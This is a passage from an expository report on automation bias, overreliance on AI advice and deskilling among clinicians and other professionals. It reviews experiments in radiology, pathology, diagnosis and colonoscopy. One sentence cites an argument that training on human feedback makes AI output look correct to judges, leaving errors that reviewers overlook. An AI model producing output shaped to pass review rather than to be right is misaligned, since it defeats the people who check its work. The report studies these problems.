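### Costly errors and changing systems

Some wrong decisions do far more harm than others, so maximizing the number of correct decisions may not be the right aim. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the radiologists' follow-up recommendations that the radiologists treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding.

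Software can account for the unequal harm of different errors without a person's help. If a missed finding is twice as harmful as a false alarm, the least harmful rule is to follow up whenever the probability of disease exceeds one third, rather than one half. But the rule needs a probability that matches the true rate of disease, and a discharge letter written by a language model doesn't include a comparable probability for each of its statements.

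Systems also change, and so do the patients or documents they handle. Unless someone judges at least some cases without relying on the system's output, a decline in accuracy can go unnoticed, as it did with the sepsis model in Sánchez's review.

Reviewers can detect a rise in a system's error rate without checking every case. Suppose they examine one case in twenty and catch half of the errors in those cases. If the error rate rises from 2% to 10%, they will find about five errors per 100 reviews instead of one. Reaching 100 reviews takes 2,000 cases, which a large hospital may handle in days and a small practice in months. The reviewers must also still be able to do the work themselves, and deferring to the system can erode that skill.

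### When a check pays

For an individual case, a check is worth making when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose an undetected error costs £1,000, a check catches half of all errors, and each check costs £15 of the professional's time. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, a check saves £50 on average and is worth making. Checks are no longer worth making when the error rate falls below 3%. At 2%, for example, a check saves only £10 on average.

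Whether deferring is a mistake depends on the stakes and on whether the user can tell where errors are likely. If an error would cost £10,000, a check saves £100 on average even at the 2% error rate. An overall rate of 2% could also be 10% in one recognisable tenth of the cases and about 1% in the rest, in which case it pays to check that tenth and accept the others.

The formula assumes that checking never does harm, but a checker may also replace right answers with wrong ones. Suppose the error rate is again 10% and the checker wrongly overturns 5% of the system's correct answers, at a cost of £1,000 each. These mistakes cost an average of £45 per case, which reduces the £50 saving to £5, less than the £15 cost of checking. Much of the case against human oversight of accurate systems depends on this kind of loss.

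Agarwal and colleagues made a similar calculation using their experimental data. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and used the AI's prediction to assign each X-ray to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI. For airspace opacity, one of the two main findings they studied, the AI alone should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

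*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that if cases are assigned by the AI's own confidence, people may never review the answers that are confident and wrong. Reviewing a random sample of the confident answers would uncover some of these errors.

### People with AI against AI alone

Several medical experiments have compared people alone, people with AI and AI alone. Goh and colleagues tested 50 physicians on six diagnostic cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) examined decisions about what to do for the patient. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised the scores of the 92 physicians in that second trial by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. Everett and colleagues tested 70 physicians on the same cases as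 the first trial. *RareLens* (2026) covers a system for the care of rare diseases.

| Study and task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | 75% | 82% (physician first), 85% (AI first) | 87% |
| *RareLens*, rare diseases | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

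The first two rows show median scores, the third shows means, and the last shows the share of cases handled successfully from start to finish. The AI alone had the highest figure in every row, but its lead was only one point in the management trial and was not statistically significant in the trial by Everett and colleagues. The two-point difference between physicians with and without GPT-4 in the first row could also be due to chance.

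The first and third rows are the most useful to compare because the cases were identical and GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both. Physicians barely improved with an ordinary chatbot, but did better with a system that set out where their analysis and the AI's agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis and invited discussion. How far physicians using AI fall short of AI alone therefore seems to depend partly on how they work with it, although these were separate trials with different participants. Even the better arrangement did some harm. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases, though they rose in 36%.

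The rare-disease physicians fared worse. They too committed to an assessment before they saw the AI's output, but they succeeded less than half as often as the AI did alone. Their unaided success rate was 0.8%, so they probably had little basis for choosing which parts of the AI's output to reject.

Newer models have strengthened the claim that AI can be more accurate than professionals. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced physicians on 79 emergency cases from a Boston hospital. Two other physicians judged the diagnoses without knowing their source. At triage, when the least was known about the patient, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the two physicians. By admission to a ward or intensive care, the figures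 were 79.7% for o1 and 75.9% and 68.4% for the physicians.

In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, published in *Science* in April 2026, the AI worked from written records alone, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The results support the first premise of the argument for deference, but they don't show whether a physician's review would have helped, because the study did not test physicians working with o1.

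Results from many experiments agree with the table. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experimental studies and found that combinations of people and AI scored, on average, 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. The combinations outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Emanuel and his co-authors relied on this finding in *JAMA*.

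Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their earlier work in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.35 below whichever did better separately, the people or the AI. Only 54 of the 451 experiments had measured the AI alone, which the second comparison requires. Excluding outliers reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

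Together these results support deferring to the AI where it is clearly better, but they don't show how an organisation would know when that is the case. Vaccaro and colleagues identified the better party from each experiment's scores, whereas a hospital or law firm has to choose beforehand. People using AI can also do worse than the AI alone and still do better than they would have without it. In the 2026 analysis, AI helped people most, compared with working alone, when it was stronger than they were.

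### Why the radiologists gained nothing

The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues had a tool that was better than most of them, yet it did not improve their average accuracy. They had not ignored it. Seeing the AI's predictions brought their own estimates 18.3% closer to them. To find out what went wrong, the researchers modelled how each radiologist's estimate changed, using log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that disease is present):

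Log-odds with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds from own reading

Someone who combined their own reading with the AI's evidence perfectly would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26. If the AI's evidence should have multiplied the odds of disease by 16, they behaved as if it multiplied them by about 2. This under-reliance by itself would have reduced the benefit of the AI without making any radiologist less accurate.

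The harm came from double counting, because the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as new evidence even though it was based on the same X-ray they had read. When the AI put the probability of disease between 20% and 60%, they tended to raise their own estimates, but a correct calculation would have lowered them. AI predictions therefore made the radiologists less accurate when the predictions were uncertain and more accurate when they gave a very low probability of disease, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Telling these radiologists to trust the AI more could increase both their mistaken changes and their helpful ones.

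These results come from an AI that read only images, and "accuracy" meant agreement with the averaged opinion of five specialists, since no definitive test exists for most of the conditions. The results are also in some tension with the *JAMA* essay by Emanuel and his colleagues. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay treats radiology as the exception where people and AI work best together, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. Agarwal and colleagues found that most X-rays were better left to either a physician or the AI alone.

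Professionals also disregard AI advice outside experiments: clinicians in Kenyan clinics have left AI alerts unheeded during real consultations.

### Tasks that favour the combination

A person working with an AI system has the best chance of outperforming the system alone when neither is reliably right and each knows something the other doesn't. Complex sepsis treatment seems to be such a task. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), both clinicians and AI often made poor choices. Clinicians who saw a recommended treatment made better decisions than they would have by always following it, because they adapted the advice to the patient instead of just accepting or rejecting it. Other ways of presenting the advice did not help when the advice was imperfect.

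People also gain from AI on work outside their specialty, although the AI may supply most of the improvement. With AI, the nine primary care physicians in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* doubled their adherence to guidelines on specialist cases, from 30.2% to 60.4%. They left their first plan unchanged in 7.5% of those cases, compared with 22.1% of cases from their own field. They often selected from the AI's suggestions rather than adopting them all.

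It may be better for a person and an AI to divide a task than for both to judge the same thing. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations did better when each handled a different part of the task. The experiments also differed in other ways, so they can't show that the division was the cause. For example, a lawyer might have an AI find every termination clause in a set of contracts and then personally decide which ones the client should renegotiate.

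Combining a human with an AI system can also be worthwhile without improving accuracy. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. Physicians who used it diagnosed rheumatic conditions no more accurately, but they needed less time for each case.

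## Why people accept wrong advice

A doctor may sign an AI-written letter containing a mistake because she read it before forming her own view and was swayed by it. She may also have taken smooth writing for accuracy, found checking too much work, doubted her own judgement, run out of time, or stopped checking after weeks of correct letters. The signed letter looks the same in every case, but the remedies differ. More time would help a hurried doctor but do little for one who lacks the knowledge to spot the mistake. Researchers have to vary one cause while holding the others constant to tell them apart, and only some experiments have done so.

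### Three experiments with doctors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed an AI system was suggesting a grade for each image, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
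|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions if the right ones helped. The researchers had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Unaided radiologists would probably have misgraded some of the 12 images too, so part of the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers may be due to right suggestions helping.

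Doctors trained to use AI can still accept wrong advice. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included judging their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians given the flawed set scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

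If the flawed advice did no harm on the three cases with clean recommendations, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. But everyone in the trial had taken the course, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Everyone also had access to ChatGPT's advice, so nobody knows whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done with no advice at all. (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of a remedy, with 72 physicians and the same number of planted errors.)

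Doctors sometimes find out how a patient fared, which should expose bad advice. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether it does in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an untested drug. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient had recovered.

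The classification of patients did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect and 70% of all patients recovered. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

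| Experiment and AI label | Patients treated | Physicians' rating of the drug | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, high sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, high sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Following the labels also left the physicians with less evidence for testing them. With the effective drug, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, leaving only three untreated for comparison. The remaining evidence was still enough to cast doubt on the labels, because a typical physician would have seen the treated patients in both groups recover at similar rates, about 19 of 27 with "high sensitivity" and 12 of 17 with "low sensitivity". But to notice this, physicians had to keep separate counts in their heads over 60 screens.

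Participants' trust in the labels was understandable. Vinas and colleagues did not say whether the AI had been validated, and they accept that participants probably assumed it had. Doctors learn to follow tested classifications over their own impressions of a few dozen patients. Participants' belief that the useless drug worked is harder to defend, because they would typically have seen "low sensitivity" patients recover at similar rates with it (8 of 11) and without it (13 of 19).

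### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to shift one's judgement towards the first answer one sees. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it with irrelevant numbers, where any shift is an error. But AI advice usually contains some relevant information, so shifting towards it may be sensible.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task with predictions from a working AI model that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others. The AI's prediction had nearly as much influence on the second estimate as the expert's own first estimate. In earlier research, people typically moved only about 30% of the way towards advice.

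Giving equal weight to two equally good, independent estimates is reasonable, and the AI improved the experts' accuracy overall. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the right side of a clinically important threshold moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. Some of these reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, because an expert's estimate of the same image can change in two weeks and no expert made a second estimate without the AI.

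One way to isolate anchoring is to vary how much time people have. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) proposes that people start from the AI's answer, adjust until they reach something plausible, and stop there because adjusting takes effort. If so, people with more time should end up further from a bad answer. Rosbach and colleagues report that in this research, which had people predict students' performance with AI help, time limits made it harder to move away from the AI's prediction. People who knew more about the task moved away more easily.

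*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which radiologists and other physicians received right or wrong advice on chest X-rays, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a fellow radiologist. According to Sánchez, wrong advice reduced accuracy to a similar extent under both labels, so special trust in AI isn't needed to explain the errors. Either anchoring or ordinary deference to a colleague would produce this result.

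### Mistaking length and fluency for accuracy

The cleanest evidence on the effect of explanation length comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 301 people in the United States estimated the probability that a language model had answered a question correctly. For some participants, the researchers varied the length of the model's explanation and how sure it sounded. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 words for short ones. The briefest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

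People trusted longer responses more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest responses, barely better than chance. Anchoring on the model's answer can't explain the difference in confidence, because participants saw that answer whatever the length of the explanation.

The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, at about 0.75 to 0.78, but ordinary explanations did not convey this information. Participants responded to expressions of doubt, so a model that sounds unsure when it is likely to be wrong can help users notice its errors.

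Most of these participants knew little about the subjects, and experts seem harder to persuade. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool for skin conditions. Persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker among people with more clinical training, though it didn't disappear. A doctor asking about a field she has never practised in may respond more like a layperson than her qualifications suggest.

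Other experiments give conflicting results on whether explanations raise confidence. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With explanations, their mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations made no significant difference to people's confidence in their decisions. The AI's stated certainty made a significant but small difference. Participants without explanations averaged 5.88 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.68 when it was not. The effect of an explanation probably depends on whether the reader can judge its content.

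### The effort of checking

A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the marked spot, but a physician checking a proposed diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. Sánchez suggests that this difference may be why AI has improved detection on images more reliably than open-ended diagnosis, but he calls this an untested hypothesis. A direct test would keep the advice the same while varying how hard it is to verify.

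Eye-tracking can show whether people looked at what they missed. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from the British National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. Many of the extra misses probably came from reduced attention rather than from readers studying the cancer and dismissing it.

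According to Sánchez, the readers' gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong. If they had simply become lazy, they would have looked less at everything. They may instead have been searching where the AI's prompts directed them.

Faster work can also mean less checking, but speed alone doesn't prove it. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the mean time for two radiologists to read an examination from 21 seconds to 13. Sensitivity fell by 7%, while specificity, the share of healthy women the readers correctly cleared, rose by 28%. Some of the saved time may have come from dismissing harmless findings sooner.

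### Doubting one's own judgement

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray described reliance as a balance between trust in the automation and confidence in oneself. On this view, the same system can mislead one user but not another. Years of experience are a poor measure of confidence because experienced people are usually more skilled too, so Rosbach and colleagues also asked their experts how sure they were of each unaided estimate. Greater confidence in the unaided estimate was associated with less reliance on the AI afterwards, as was longer experience.

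The surer people felt about their estimates after seeing the AI's advice, the more they had relied on it. Confident people may have used the AI more, or agreeing with it may equally have made them confident. A hospital that asks doctors how sure they are only after they have seen the AI's answer could mistake reliance for independent judgement.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes a comparison with unaided reading, which the study by Dratsch and colleagues lacked. Nine readers examined 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain, once with AI and once without. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as clear in 23% of readings, compared with 63% when they worked alone. Among moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60% without AI to 47% with it. For very experienced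 readers, it was 63% both with and without AI.

Very experienced radiologists thus accepted no false alarms in one study but, in the other, gave the wrong grade in more than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was misleading. The aneurysm result rests on only 30 readings per group. The tasks also differ, since a reader can inspect a marked vessel and see that it is normal, while adjacent BI-RADS grades have no sharp boundary between them. Dratsch and colleagues did find that inexperienced radiologists were the most easily misled when the suggested grade was too high.

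### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images to compare the same experts with and without time pressure. The AI's predictions influenced the experts more under the limit. The experts did not switch from right to wrong more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. Time pressure also made them less accurate when they worked alone, and AI support offset some of that loss, so relying on it more was partly sensible.

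Time pressure may increase reliance on AI by lowering people's confidence. In an earlier analysis by the same group, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), pathologists normally followed the AI more closely when its estimate was close to their own first one. Under time pressure, this preference weakened, and they tended to be less confident and to rely on the AI more. Experts in a hurry may therefore accept a surprising answer that they would otherwise have questioned.

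One earlier experiment found that people relied more on automation under time limits, and another found that they relied less. The errors can also occur without extreme hurry, since the physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case.

### Complacency after correct answers

Complacency is the hardest of these causes to establish from the three experiments with doctors. The radiologists in the mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which probably made the AI seem credible, but all of them saw the same ten. To test for complacency, researchers would have to give some people a long run of correct answers and others a short or mixed one, then compare how they handled the same mistake. Researchers can also follow one person over time, for example by planting errors to see whether a developer checks less as a coding session goes on.

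People can follow bad advice without first receiving a run of good advice. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, the AI's labels were uninformative from the first patient, and physicians followed them anyway. In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable, or who had a more positive attitude to AI in general, did not follow the labels significantly more than other physicians.

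People can reasonably check a system less once it has proved reliable. They become complacent when they check less than the system's record warrants, so a researcher trying to identify complacency needs to know the system's error rate as well as the user's checking habits.

### From experiments to practice

The experiments show that wrong advice can mislead doctors at every level of experience, but their percentages do not apply to hospitals. The radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in 30% of their main set of cases, and the misled physicians in half of theirs. For comparison, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from the NHS. The system cleared 94.3% of women without cancer and flagged 54.1% of those with it. Because few screened women have cancer, these figures imply that about 6% of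 the system's verdicts were wrong, nearly all of them false alarms.

Mistakes were far more common among the women who had cancer. The system failed to flag 46% of them and the first human reader missed 56%, although these figures include women whose cancer was found up to 39 months later. A radiologist working with a good system will therefore see few wrong results in a day, but when a patient does have cancer, it is not unusual for the system to miss it.

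People also behave differently in studies than at work. The radiologists in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* read a set containing far more cancers than normal screening. Without AI, they caught many more of the cancers than the radiologists who had originally screened the same women, but also raised many more false alarms. They may have been more suspicious because cancers were common, or more willing to raise an alarm because no woman would actually be called back. Either way, a radiologist in a study may be more likely than one at work to question an AI's all-clear.

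Other differences between the experiment and real practice could make doctors more or less likely to accept wrong advice. A doctor at work can examine the patient, open old records or ask a colleague, none of which the physicians treating the invented disease could do. She also has more to lose by disagreeing with the AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor aware of this risk might accept advice she privately doubts, and in the hospital's records this would look like misplaced trust.

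### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

Research on visual search suggests that people catch a smaller share of an AI system's errors when those errors are rarer. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people often miss rare items, which psychologists call the prevalence effect, and later found the same in newly trained airport screeners. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites both studies.

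In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images missed a larger share of targets and raised fewer false alarms when targets were rarer. In one version of the task, they missed more than half of the targets when 10% of images contained one. Pooling several people's judgements usually reduced misses, but it didn't in this version because a majority vote is wrong when most voters make the same mistake.

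Part of the effect comes from sound reasoning. Suppose a reviewer notices an odd phrase that is ten times as common in wrong AI answers as in right ones. If 30% of answers are wrong, as in the mammography experiment, the phrase raises the probability of an error to 81%. If only 2% are wrong, the same phrase raises it to 17%. A reviewer who rejects answers only when they are more likely wrong than right would catch the error in the experiment but accept it at work. She would do better to check further when she sees the phrase, but with errors this rare, most of those checks would find nothing, and she may stop making them.

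The errors that remain may also be harder to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns AI systems that carry out safety research, argues that training on human feedback makes output look correct to human judges, so the remaining errors resemble those that people overlook. The same could happen with a drafting tool trained on its users' corrections, because users correct only the mistakes they notice.

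People may catch a smaller share of a more accurate system's errors, but this doesn't make the system worse overall. If the error rate falls from 30% to 2% and the share of errors people catch falls from a half to a fifth, the number of errors they miss still drops from 15 per 100 answers to fewer than 2.

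## Changed work habits and lost skills

Even a professional who accepts only correct AI answers can become dependent on the system. Dependence means that a person or workplace performs worse without the system than before adopting it, or can no longer do the work without it.

### How people become dependent

People become dependent on a tool when they reorganise their work around it, lose a skill through disuse, or never learn the skill. A law firm reorganises its work, for example, when it doubles each solicitor's caseload because AI summarises the contracts. If the AI fails, the firm will miss deadlines even though every solicitor can still review a contract. The firm needs more time or staff, whereas a solicitor who has forgotten how to review a contract needs practice, and a trainee who never learned needs to be taught.

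For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea to go without them for four working days. Six were students, and the others included a junior developer and an English teacher. In diaries, they described putting tasks off, struggling to choose search terms and feeling reluctant to ask other people for help. They often underestimated how long work would take. One graduate student stopped trying to write perfect English in emails to her professor.

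Oh and colleagues interpreted these difficulties as signs of adapted work practices rather than lost skill. But some participants described more serious problems. The junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". An undergraduate said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The researchers had chosen people whose questionnaire scores indicated dependence, so these accounts don't show how common such problems are. Participants also knew they would get their tools back within days, so it made sense to postpone work.

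In a larger survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that when they programmed with AI, they less often searched documentation and forums, stepped through code with a debugger, or talked problems through with peers. They reported the largest drop in searching, but said they found and fixed bugs about as much as before. If these reports are accurate, developers still fix bugs but get less practice at tracing them by hand. A survey can't show whether their skill has declined.

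Skills can fade after long disuse. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated, non-AI accounting software for more than a decade. By the time they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### When losing a skill does harm

Many surgeons now learn to operate through small incisions or with robots and get little practice at open surgery. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon and hospital executive Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Some 15 to 20 years later, he says, they can handle many of those complications without doing so. This is one surgeon's recollection, unsupported by data on complication rates. For complications that still require open surgery, a hospital can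 keep a few surgeons who can operate both ways, provided that one of them can reach the patient in time.

A ship's navigator who can't find a position from the stars loses nothing while satellite navigation works. If someone jams the signal, every ship in the area loses it at the same time, and none can borrow a navigator from another. A false satellite position is more dangerous. A star sight might reveal the mistake, but a navigator who can't take one would keep following the wrong course.

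Professionals who use AI have a problem closer to the navigator's, because they need some of their old skill to check the output. A developer who can't debug may be unable to tell that AI-written code is wrong, even if the tool is available every day. Losing a skill does little harm if the tool rarely fails, its failures are obvious and someone else can step in. For example, a navigator can safely forget a method of calculation once a second, independent instrument has replaced it. However, a radiologist who can no longer read scans has little basis for rejecting an AI's all-clear.

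The harm also depends on how often people have to work unaided. Suppose that after doctors start using AI, the share of patients in whom they find a disease without its help falls by six percentage points. A hospital that examines 10,000 patients a year and loses its AI for 1% of them will miss the disease in about six more patients than before it adopted AI. If it uses AI for only half of its patients, it will miss the disease in about 300 more, and the AI will have to find at least that many extra cases in the other half to make up for them.

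### Testing people without the tool

Lenharo also reports a 2026 survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in the United States worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey measured opinion, so it doesn't show whether they had lost skills. People may worry about skills they still have, or fail to notice that a skill has faded.

A direct test takes the tool away and compares people's unaided performance with what they achieved before they began using it. Other things may have changed in the meantime, so the researcher also needs a similar group that never had the tool:

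Effect of using the tool = users' change in unaided performance − non-users' change over the same period

If healthier patients are coming in and non-users' detection rate falls by four points while users' rate falls by six, only two points of the users' fall can be due to the tool. Trainees who have always worked with AI have no score from before they used it, so the researcher has to compare them with trainees who learned without it.

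The length of a test without AI also matters. On the first day, a developer may be slow just because she has to find the documentation again. If she regains her old speed within a week, the cause was probably a change in habits. If she still can't solve problems she used to solve, she has probably lost some skill.

### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence that AI can reduce professionals' unaided performance comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies,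 and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, as part of a randomised trial in which it was on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues looked back at the colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. Allowing for chance, the fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

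The patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 of these colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382, with and without AI, in the second. The later patients in the unaided group were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for sex and for whether patients were 60 or older, the researchers still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma. They could not adjust for how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, because they had no record of it.

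Some of the fall may also have been a return to normal. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, and one dropped 12.1 points from 39.7%. A centre that has an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three, whatever tools it uses.

Doctors also did no better with the AI on than they had before its introduction, with a detection rate of 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by 8.1 points, so one would have expected about 36% if the doctors and patients had stayed the same. Perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors searched less carefully whether the AI was on or off. A group of similar centres without AI would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

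Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. People with decades of experience seem unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognise an adenoma. They may have grown used to the AI's prompts and paid less attention on days without it. In a letter published under the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that when a tool takes over one part of the job, doctors may move their attention to other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. A reminder may be enough for doctors who have stopped searching as closely, but those who have forgotten what to look for need retraining.

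A later trial did withdraw the AI completely. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured how often doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors and finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, during the period of AI use | After AI was removed |
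|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced: any adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced: polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced: polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while using it, but there was no clear evidence that they kept the improvement afterward. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been a temporary effect of switching between AI-assisted and unaided work, which disappears once the AI is gone. Yuichi Mori co-authored both studies, which had different results.

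The Norwegian trial does not fully contradict the Polish study. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies, so the missed growths may have been mostly less serious. A Norwegian doctor could have missed more polyps smaller than 5 mm without changing the measured rate. The inexperienced doctors also gained practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven performed no more than 25 colonoscopies in the final phase.

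The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another reassuring study, in which Okumura and colleagues examined more than 4,700 colonoscopies at one centre over three years. Doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline, and those who had started with high rates improved. The research team included developers of the AI system, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. The editorial also says that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, but all the doctors in that study were highly experienced.

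In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń and two co-authors called their Polish study "hypothesis-generating" and said that researchers still had to find out whether the effect was genuine. The study gives hospitals a reason to measure how well doctors perform without AI, but it does not establish that AI makes experienced doctors lose their skills.

### Learning to code with AI

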